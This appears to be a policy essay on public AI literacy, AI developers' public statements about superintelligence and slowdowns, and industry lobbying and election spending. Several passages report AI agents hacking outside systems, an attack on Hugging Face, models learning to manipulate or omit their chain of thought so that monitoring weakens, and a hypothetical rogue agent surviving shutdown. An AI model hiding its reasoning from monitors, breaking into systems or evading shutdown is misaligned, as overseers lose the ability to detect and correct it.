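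People's own use of AI gives them a partial view of it. About half of American adults used chatbots in February, most commonly to search for information, and only 6% had ever used Claude. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes doesn't see the agents that run experiments for hours inside AI companies. People who use AI more seem less pessimistic about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of non-users, though this may be because people who like AI use it more. Still, 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

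Most adults depend on the news and social media for the rest of what they know about AI. Morris defines AI literacy as an understanding of what AI is, how it works and how it is changing, and notes that few adults have access to formal teaching in it. She argues that American media exaggerate in several directions. Some stories say AI will soon cure every disease, and others say it will cause human extinction, that it is useless, or that it is an ordinary technology that will spread slowly. Morris studied the stories rather than their audiences, so her paper does not show how many people believe each one.

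AI is also becoming a source of information, including about itself. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results, and 13% got news from chatbots. If a scandal broke about a company's model, some people would ask that model what had happened.

Pollsters can partly overcome the lack of knowledge by informing people first. In August 2025 the Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefed people before asking for their views, telling them that some experts fear AI could become uncontrollable and that others disagree. Polls like this are a better guide to what people would want if they had heard the arguments, but politicians answer to voters who mostly haven't heard them.

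### Does readiness depend on public understanding?

If a government halted the largest training runs for two years, share prices would probably fall, some medical research would slow down, and opponents would blame the government for both. Voters who had heard only that AI "might be dangerous" could easily change their minds, while those who understood the purpose of the halt might accept these effects. The present majorities are large, but their support has not been tested in this way.

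Some emergency measures also need people to cooperate. Morris gives the example of COVID vaccines, which did not end the pandemic by themselves, partly because some people who could get them refused. If a rogue AI agent were running on ten million home computers and officials asked the owners to unplug them, a million machines would still be running even if 90% of owners complied. Shutting down the other nine million might stop an attack that relies on sheer numbers, but it would not stop an agent that needs only one machine to survive.

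Fear of AI can itself cause harm. Early this year, somebody attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and tried to set fire to the company's headquarters. Morris warns that predictions of doom could inspire more such violence. People who are confident they can spot fake videos could also be easy to deceive in a crisis, for example with a fake recording of a governor ordering an evacuation.

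There is a good argument that specialists matter far more than public understanding. During the PHP emergency in October, visitors to the BBC's website did not need to know what PHP was, because its staff could deal with the problem. Likewise, airline passengers depend on pilots and air traffic controllers without needing to understand the radar. Teaching a whole country about AI would take years, and much of what people learned would be out of date by the end. A government could train a few hundred emergency staff much sooner.

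Better knowledge might not change what people want. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of respondents said they would want a human doctor involved in their care even if an AI system had proved more reliable.

Many technology experts also want institutions to act first. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) describes a survey of 386 experts that Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center conducted between December 2025 and February 2026. It was not a random sample. The center invited more than 4,000 people and fewer than one in ten replied, so the percentages describe only those who answered.

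Of these experts, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and society within ten years. 56% thought that once AI had that role, it would influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. About half expected people to be at least somewhat resilient to these changes, while 45% expected little or no resilience. Many of those who wrote essays thought that most people would accept AI's influence and feel no need to resist it.

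Anderson and Rainie call the experts' agenda "institutions-first" because the largest problems would come from systems that no individual can change. For example, if a bank's AI unfairly refuses someone a loan, that person needs a right to appeal more than a course in machine learning. But the experts also want schools to teach people to notice when AI is influencing them and to keep making their own decisions.

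Specialists can probably fix some emergencies on their own, such as a flaw in widely used software. But an engineered virus might require millions of people to stay at home or accept a new vaccine. They would not need to know how AI had helped to design the virus, but they would have to believe the officials who told them what to do. With trust this low, governments could start by agreeing before a crisis who will speak to the public and how people can check that a message is real.

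## How do AI developers describe their own part in the transition?

If an AI system escaped control, officials and the public would depend on its developer for much of their information about it. Yet most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These leaders have written at length about superintelligence and why their companies should build it. Most of them now call it dangerous as well as useful, and some became noticeably more worried during 2026.

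### OpenAI's growing alarm

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) described a fairly gentle transition. It said that AI had passed the Turing test, in which a computer must seem human in conversation, and that not much about the world had changed. OpenAI expected rapid progress over the next few years but thought daily life would "still feel surprisingly constant", because the way people live is slow to change. But it also warned that the economic transition might be very difficult and that superintelligence could be catastrophic.

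OpenAI described two views of what was coming and did not choose between them. In the first, AI is a "normal technology" that ordinary policy can handle, much as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. In the second, superintelligence arrives faster than society can adapt in the usual way, and ordinary regulation can't do much about it. OpenAI wanted few new rules for AI about as capable as the systems of the time, and certainly not different rules in each US state. For superintelligence, it proposed working closely with the executive branches of several governments.

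Ten months later, Pachocki gave a much more alarming account:

| | OpenAI, November 2025 | Pachocki, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Rapid, but daily life stays fairly constant | Could continue into recursive self-improvement |
| Society | "Finds ways to co-evolve" with technology | Nobody is prepared |
| Slowing down | Safety research can help the world decide whether to do it | Voluntary slowdowns should become common until shared safety standards exist |
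| Rules | Few new ones for the AI of the day | Compulsory safety standards for further development |

Pachocki concluded that no company understands alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Scaling here means training AI with more and more computing power.

His reasons are partly technical. OpenAI's main way of checking whether a model has bad intentions is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company has tried not to reward or punish this reasoning during training, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve harder problems without writing any of it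 down. As they become more capable, OpenAI can rely on the method less.

Pachocki says that during the attack on Hugging Face, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of their training. They had learned some of the right behaviour but did not extend it to a new situation.

The two texts are not strictly comparable, because the first represents OpenAI's position and the second was published under one executive's name. OpenAI had also raised the possibility of a slowdown in 2025. It expected AI to make only "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but its own models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026. If a company that can see its unreleased models was wrong by about two years, governments should not plan around any single forecast.

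### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three ways the next few years might go. In the first, progress stalls, which would give society the most time to adapt. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, but even if progress did stall, it expects that a firm of 100 people could do the work of 1,000 as today's AI spreads.

In the second future, AI does most of the research while people choose its direction and judge the results. A firm of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Governments could offer much better services, but they could also watch whole populations or tailor propaganda to each citizen. Anthropic thinks the world is probably heading this way.

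In the third scenario, AI designs its own successors, and the supply of computing power largely determines how fast it improves. People mostly oversee and check the work. The models might be good enough at alignment research to solve problems people have not, or wise enough to stop if they can't solve them. But small faults could also worsen from one model to the next until people lost control. Anthropic says it has no good intuitions about what this world would be like.

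Anthropic then makes a heavily qualified promise. It "expects" that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, and if everyone could check that the others had really done so. Anthropic has said it will help build the systems for checking this, but they do not exist yet, so the promise does not currently require it to slow down or pause.

It would also be hard to fulfil even if everybody meant well. If five frontier developers all had to stop, and each independently had an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all five would stop is about one in three (0.8⁵). In practice their decisions would affect one another, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but it argues that this would only change which company was in front.

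The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further in his own essays. In January, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026), he called the arrival of powerful AI "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared AI to aircraft, which a regulator can keep on the ground until they pass its tests, and asked for similar laws for AI. By September he wanted the companies themselves to slow down, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

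He gave two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The Hugging Face attack had also worried him, and he feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. He argues that models at the time could not deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. This is a reasonable point about alignment research, but lawmakers and treaty negotiators could also have used the time. It is less clear that they would have used it well. In his June essay, Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma and argues that laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have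 missed the most important risks.

Under the slowdown Amodei proposes, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although five months earlier his company, Anthropic, had said that the world should have the option of a temporary pause. Someone could want that option and hope never to use it, but a government relying on Anthropic's support for a pause would need to ask which statement applied. The essay also proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

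### Superintelligence for everyone

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, describes his company as a supplier of superintelligence rather than a guardian. In a July 2025 letter, he promised "personal superintelligence" that would help each person pursue their own goals. Fortune (2025) reported that he contrasted this with AI that might become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". Fox Business' *Zuckerberg wants to give everyone their own personal superintelligence* reported that he also argued Meta could afford the infrastructure and knew how to reach billions of people.

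A year later, Zuckerberg wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it" (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). In August he published a longer essay, days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026). He argued that the best protection against the dangers of AI is a balance of power, and that the way to achieve it is to spread superintelligence widely.

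Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta released the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer and promised those of a larger one. This moves some power to users, because anyone who has a model's weights can run it without asking Meta. People who rely on an assistant that runs on Meta's computers have much less power, because the company can change or withdraw the assistant at any time. Zuckerberg also said that an independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases, but that would not cover a model Meta kept for its own use.

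The trade publication PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the August essay and none of "advertising", although advertising earned Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter and pays for the computing. Word counts are weak evidence, but this omission matters because a personal assistant that had information about its user's goals and belonged to a company that sells advertisements would have a conflict of interest, which the essay does not mention.

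On 22 November, two days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, Wang said AI would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and that the remaining obstacles were know-how, "plumbing" and experiments. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement. He also criticised the AI industry for believing that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely, which he called "lazy thinking".

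Wang's position is not entirely clear, since he said both that superintelligence is arriving and that this path is not inevitable. He may have meant that people can still decide what kind of AI to build and how much to hand over to it. But another of his remarks is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's plan. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying it is hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. If he is right, giving everyone such an AI would not give them power, because none of them could control it, and Zuckerberg's balance of power would be between the AIs rather than between people.

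OpenAI makes a milder version of the same offer. In 2025 it said it expected access to advanced AI to become a basic utility like electricity or clean water. Pachocki lists a "personal AGI" for everyone among the company's three main aims, and says another of the three, surviving the next few years, is by far the most urgent.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, has mostly asked for outside institutions. In July he called for a body to set AI standards, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*. The body would be independent but American-led, and could force developers to slow the spread of their most advanced systems, according to Darth Sahara's *Глава Google DeepMind призвал создать независимую организацию для оценки мощнейших ИИ-моделей* (2026). On 1 December he publicly supported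 Prime Minister Burnham and called AI regulation and governance "very important", according to IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).

In between, Hassabis was much less supportive of regulation. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) summarises an October interview with the Wall Street Journal in which he said it was completely wrong to regulate something people do not yet fully understand. He thought this would almost certainly produce bad rules, which do more harm than having none. He also said the public was not prepared for what AGI would do to the economy and to people's sense of their own value, and that curing serious diseases would be the best way to win the public over.

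A standards body could perhaps meet Hassabis's objection, since it could revise its tests more quickly than a parliament can amend a law. But his forecast leaves little time to wait for a better understanding. For years he expected AGI in five to ten years. He shortened this to three to five early in 2026, and to two to three by October. This is striking because his definition of AGI is demanding. He would give an AI only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and see whether it could work out Einstein's discoveries of 1905, including special relativity. The European AI Act took more than three years to come into force, so on his forecast, a law begun at the time of the interview could easily take effect after AGI arrived.

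Elon Musk of xAI has been less reflective, at least lately. Giella reports that on the day Wang gave his warning, Musk wrote that SpaceX had landed a spacecraft without AI but would use "a lot of SI", or superintelligence, in future. Musk treats superintelligence there simply as a useful tool, though one post is weak evidence of a company's views.

### Five roles

The developers claim five roles between them, and most claim more than one:

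| Role | The claim | A clear example |
|---|---|---|
| Informant | We tell the world what is coming | Anthropic publishes figures on how much of its research AI does |
| Careful leader | A careful company in front makes the others safer | Amodei hopes rivals will copy Anthropic's safety practices |
| Builder of defences | People need powerful AI to protect them from other AI | Pachocki wants AI that stops rogue agents in real time |
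| Willing party to a joint slowdown | We would slow down if the others did | Anthropic's promise in June |
| Supplier of power to individuals | Everyone should have a superintelligence of their own | Zuckerberg's letter and essays |

All five roles give a company a reason to keep building AI. An informant has to be near the frontier to have anything to report, and a company that will slow down only if others do can continue until they agree. The claims may still be true, but a company that simply wanted to keep going could make any of them, so the claims alone are weak evidence of its motives.

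The developers' role as informants is the easiest to defend. Nobody outside the companies could have discovered how much of their research AI now does, and Anthropic has been unusually willing to say where that might lead. Its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance at more than 60% that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei considers it his duty to be open about the risks. He thinks people are worried because the risks are real, and he rejects the idea that the industry needs better marketing.

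Some readers still see marketing in developers' warnings, because saying that a product may soon transform the world also advertises it. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as partly an attempt to position his company. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in *When AI builds itself*. When he resigned from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon said that the people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which suggests that developers say much the same in private.

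AI developers have a stake in how their work is seen, so readers can give more weight to what they say against their own interests. Pachocki gained nothing obvious by revealing that OpenAI's main monitoring method is getting weaker. By contrast, a claim that AI makes a company's engineers several times more productive could help the company sell AI. This approach doesn't help with what a company leaves out. Amodei concedes this about Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

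Pachocki considers the need for defences the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He writes that AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and that there is only a narrow window in which to secure critical systems with the best models. Project Glasswing partly supports him, because it gave defenders a head start. But the bottlenecks were checking and patching flaws, and a model that only finds flaws faster does not help with those. The companies' own agents also carried out several of this year's attacks. If each generation of AI is the threat that the next has to defend against, this argument will never justify slowing down. Pachocki seems aware of this, since he warns that the need for defences must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

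### The argument for a careful leader

Zuckerberg wrote in August that he could not understand why people who expect AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. Anthropic's founders have an answer, which Amodei gives most fully in his November essay. It depends on four premises:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence whether or not we take part.
2. A leading company influences how the others behave.
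3. We are more careful than the companies that would otherwise lead.
4. Our taking part does not speed things up by much.

If all four are true, the world is safer with the company than without it.

Most people in the industry accept that somebody will build superintelligence, a belief that is partly self-fulfilling. Several companies in the United States and China are trying, and one company giving up would hardly stop the rest. But if three developers each continue because the other two would, each is right about the others, yet superintelligence is inevitable only because all three reason this way. Pachocki comes close to describing this situation. He says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because that is the only way to stay at the frontier, but he does not necessarily think greatly accelerating this research is the right choice for everyone together.

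Amodei replies that democracies cannot let authoritarian states build AI first. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that includes China. He favours trying to reach such an agreement. The premise covers only whether superintelligence arrives, but it also matters whether it arrives in three years or in fifteen. With twelve more years, governments could finish most of the laws and emergency plans they have barely begun.

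There is some evidence that AI companies copy one another's safety practices. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he asks those who chose it for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. In September he promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Giella reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "a great idea" and said his company would do the same. OpenAI had its own reasons to invite evaluators so soon after the Hugging Face attack, but Anthropic's example probably helped.

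Letting evaluators in is a fairly small burden on a company, though. A practice that made a company lose its lead would be harder to spread this way, because rivals would have a strong reason not to copy it. Companies also copy one another's faster methods. In a footnote, Amodei says the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front, which weakens the case for being the leader rather than a close follower.

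Not every developer can be more careful than the others, but Anthropic has a better claim than most. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic, credits it with a relatively strong safety culture. He also thinks that this culture is still inadequate, and that even the best available company can fall short of what is needed. The events of the summer support his view, because Claude models also broke into outside systems. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission, though he admits many mistakes. Outsiders can check some of these sacrifices, such as a delayed release, but cannot easily tell how much the company would otherwise have earned.

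The premise about speed is the weakest, and Amodei acknowledges "a real tension". A leading company has more influence over the others, but being ahead also accelerates the field. Rivals learn from a better model what is possible, and their investors have a reason to spend more. Nobody knows how large this effect has been, because nobody can observe how the field would have developed without Anthropic.

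Any assessment of whether a careful AI company reduces risk has to include how much it speeds up the arrival of superintelligence. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a disaster would be 20% if the company stayed out, that its good example reduces this to 15%, and that each year of preparation the world loses adds two percentage points. The company then does more harm than good if it brings superintelligence forward by more than two and a half years. By the same figures, the extra "year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain by slowing down would reduce the risk by two to four points, compared with five for the company's good example.

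The argument is therefore more persuasive for a company that stays close to the front and tries hard to arrange a joint slowdown than for one that tries to be first. Amodei has moved in that direction. He says his theory of how to make AI safe has not changed, but he now thinks that good steering is not enough and the companies must also slow down.

### Words and conduct

The companies' research programmes are the least consistent with their warnings. According to Pachocki, OpenAI has chosen not to concentrate on making its models better at mathematical research because it is giving priority to recursive self-improvement. Part of the reason for this priority is that he wants automated researchers to work on alignment. But the same researchers could also speed up OpenAI's other work, and his essay does not say how the company would divide their time. Fortune reported that OpenAI stresses that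 people still decide "whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", but those people work for OpenAI, which faces competition from other companies.

Zuckerberg has called on every developer, including Meta, to devote the vast majority of its computing power to serving people rather than to recursive self-improvement. This would be a real restriction if companies kept to it, but it could still leave a lot of computing power for self-improvement. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on equipment and buildings this year, mostly for AI, and a tenth of that would be about $14 billion. Meta has also raised the lower end of its spending forecast in every quarterly report since January.

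Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic called for the option of a pause while it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. The company filed the papers in October. Shareholders usually want growth, and a pause would cost them money. But a company that cared only about its share price would be unlikely to announce before the sale that it might stop developing its main product. Anthropic also has an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that is meant to hold it to its mission. Nobody will know whether the trust would insist on a costly slowdown until it has to decide.

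Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of that month, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them.

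OpenAI denies that it disbanded its preparedness team. The two sides' accounts, reported in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), differ less than they seem to. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects, such as biological risks and computer security. OpenAI says they all report to its new head of safety, Saachi Jain. The arrangement may bring safety specialists closer to the people who train the models, but risks that span two subjects can be missed. For example, if an AI agent broke into a laboratory's computers to obtain the design of a virus, the security and biology teams might each expect the other to deal with it.

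Several companies have held back models, which is the best evidence that they mean some of what they say. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, though the model was also very expensive to run, so caution may not have been the only reason. Wang says Meta delayed its Muse model for months. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June is weaker evidence, because the government had asked for it.

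Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to protect the public, but its own researchers were already using the model in March, a month before the company announced it. The model was also speeding up their research. Limiting access made an attack by outsiders less likely but did not slow the development of the next model. It may even have widened Anthropic's lead, since competitors could not use the model.

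A developer that wanted to show it would slow down could say in advance what would make it do so. Anthropic argues that a credible joint pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Pachocki's promise that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own "as needed" specifies none of these. If outsiders learned that OpenAI had started a larger training run, they could not tell whether it had broken its promise or decided that there was no need to wait.

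## Do the developers' descriptions shape law and public debate?

A minister who wants to prepare for superintelligence needs to know how fast AI is improving, which dangers are serious and which remedies could work. Much of the advice on all three comes from companies that sell AI. Good advice would save the government time, but slanted advice could lead it to prepare for the wrong danger or to conclude that nothing can be done.

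Influence is difficult to prove. A senator may repeat a company's phrase because the company was persuasive, because both took it from the same article, or because the phrase was already common. Developers clearly supply many of the facts and some of the words in the debate over AI. There is less evidence that they have changed laws, and most of the public still distrusts AI developers.

### Facts and vocabulary

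The paper by Chan and colleagues illustrates how much the debate depends on the companies. Its 22 authors include Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark and Anton Korinek of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Its evidence that AI is taking over AI research comes largely from figures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google chose to publish. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that only the companies have much of the data governments need.

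A company can affect the debate without saying anything false by choosing what to measure. For example, Anthropic reports how much of its code Claude writes. If it had instead reported how many hours its engineers spend correcting that code, the same research might have looked less automated, and nobody outside the company could have published a competing figure.

Still, Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider making companies report standard measurements to governments and outside auditors, and limiting how much AI's abilities may grow in a given period, so the paper is not a list of industry requests. They warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

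Developers have also popularised some of the debate's vocabulary. After Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread rapidly on social media, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. OpenAI said it saw early signs of recursive self-improvement in its own systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened an "RSI Lab". Anthropic partly intended this. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, Clark said the company likes to "socialize the concept" and wanted to reach lawmakers before they heard about it elsewhere. By the end of November, Britain's prime minister was warning about AI that improves itself without human direction.

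But Anthropic did not invent the idea. I. J. Good described it in 1965, Eliezer Yudkowsky made it central to his work on AI safety in the 2000s, and OpenAI had used the phrase in a blog post in December 2025. Anthropic added new figures and publicized the idea. Burnham could have heard of it from any of these sources.

The developers' wording can still affect what people notice. "AI that builds itself" leaves out the executives who buy the chips and approve each training run. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, describes Johnson and Verdicchio's warning that debates about AI risk can mistake human autonomy for the machine's. Lawmakers may look for a way to switch off the machine if they see the process as the AI's doing, or for a way to regulate the company if they see it as the company's.

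### Which remedies seem possible?

In 2025 OpenAI argued that ordinary regulation could do little if superintelligence came very fast, so it preferred to work with governments' executive branches. It also opposed separate AI rules in each US state.

American policy soon looked rather like OpenAI's proposal. In December President Trump signed an order meant to curb state regulation, and in June he created a voluntary testing framework run by the executive branch. But he had his own reasons for both, including competition with China. Ten days after the June order, the government restricted two of Anthropic's models, a step no developer had asked for. The resemblance is weak evidence that OpenAI caused the policy.

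OpenAI's conclusion also doesn't follow from its premise alone. If legislatures are too slow to act during a crisis, they can pass laws beforehand that take effect when one begins, as many countries do for epidemics and floods. A government that accepted OpenAI's reasoning too quickly might never consider this option.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for industry ideas in six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, sorting about 15 hours of testimony into themes. Senators and industry witnesses shared three of them: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American AI protects American values. Ten witnesses came from the technology industry, out of a total that the paper gives as 21 in one place and 16 in another.

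The best example concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said OpenAI hoped to build tools that might one day help with climate change and cancer, but added that its current systems could not. At the second hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's caveat.

The evidence on inevitability is less convincing. An Nvidia executive told the third hearing that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", and Leach points out that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker used it at the first hearing, so he cannot have taken it from that testimony. At the first hearing, Senator Chris Coons also worried about AI that serves the Chinese Communist Party, well before a company's chief executive warned about Chinese-style regulation at the fifth. The senators may have heard these ideas earlier from the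 industry or from other sources.

The idea that AI development is inevitable affected how at least one senator saw his options. Blumenthal said he did not think a pause would happen and compared AI to a gold rush. Two witnesses at that hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter calling for a pause, so he had not heard only from companies. Leach selects representative examples and does not count them, so readers cannot tell how often senators accepted an industry claim and how often they challenged one.

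### The race with China

The best-known argument against regulating American AI is that China would overtake the United States. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said the way to win was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that officials and AI companies use the language of national security to avoid rules. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, says the industry has also used the argument to oppose antitrust and privacy laws and to seek public money.

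American fears about Chinese AI did not start with companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces them to 2017, when China's government published a national AI plan and Anthropic did not yet exist. The article accepts that some people who talk of a race are sincere, but says others want government contracts, looser rules or returns on their investments. It also reports evidence that talk of a race misrepresents what China is trying to do with AI.

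The claim that the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence could become true if enough people believed it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI development does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But if Americans insisted that there was a race, China might feel forced to start racing even if it is not doing so now.

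Even in a real race, how much regulation reduced a country's lead would depend on the rule. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and the government makes them wait 30 days before releasing each model. If they keep working on the next model in the meantime, their lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. A two-year halt could erase the lead. "Regulation would lose the race" covers both rules, so it is a poor guide to any particular law.

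RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that public opinion broadly matches the White House's talk of a competition for AI dominance. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters would rather have stricter rules, even if this let China take the lead.

Politicians have been easier to persuade. Trump withdrew his draft testing order in May because he worried that it would hold American companies back against China. He later signed a weaker version. This is the clearest case where the race argument seems to have changed policy, although it does not show that he got the argument from a company.

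### Lobbying and elections

Companies also pay lobbyists to make their case in person. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying, over four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1 million, up from $560,000, Axios reported in *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Meta spent $7.1 million that quarter.

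The two younger companies are catching up in lobbying spending. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, a record for each (Quartz, 2026). From July to September, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip company Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta alone still spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

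These figures measure effort rather than results, and the companies do not all want the same thing. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The head of one AI safety group told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The midterm elections show that this is wrong, because two rival networks of political committees, both with backers from frontier developers, spent heavily on them:

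| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light rules, with one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| Spending in the Bores primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

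Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of the writer Molly White's spending tracker, lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and $25 million from the Brockmans, out of the $80.8 million the network raised. OpenAI is not on the list. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, since a gift for policy advertising can free other donors' money for elections.

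Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Sledge counts $21.3 million spent on Bores alone, out of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries. He lost, although the side supporting him spent nearly twice as much as the side opposing him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a critic but did not clearly gain an ally.

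The networks did no better in November. They spent $79 million on 68 seats over the election cycle, but most of the Republicans that either side supported in close races lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest bet was $4.8 million for a Senate candidate whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

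The spending may have had an effect even where it failed to win elections. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might hesitate to sponsor a similar bill, and this would not show up in election results. The spending could also help the industry's opponents. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group's organisers attributed some of their donations to anger at the industry's campaign against candidates who favour regulation.

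### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over government that rules serve the industry instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to it because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. A faster transition would make the first two problems worse. Officials with a week to write a rule would have little choice but to ask the companies how their systems worked.

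Companies can capture regulators without bribery or even disagreement. If an agency invites comments on a draft rule, a company can submit evidence from systems that nobody else has been able to study. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how such comments bring evidence to regulators. It cites an interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), who asked 17 experts on AI policy how companies might capture it. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influencing which issues officials consider, and 13 named direct advocacy. These are the opinions of a small group of experts, and they don't measure how many rules companies have changed.

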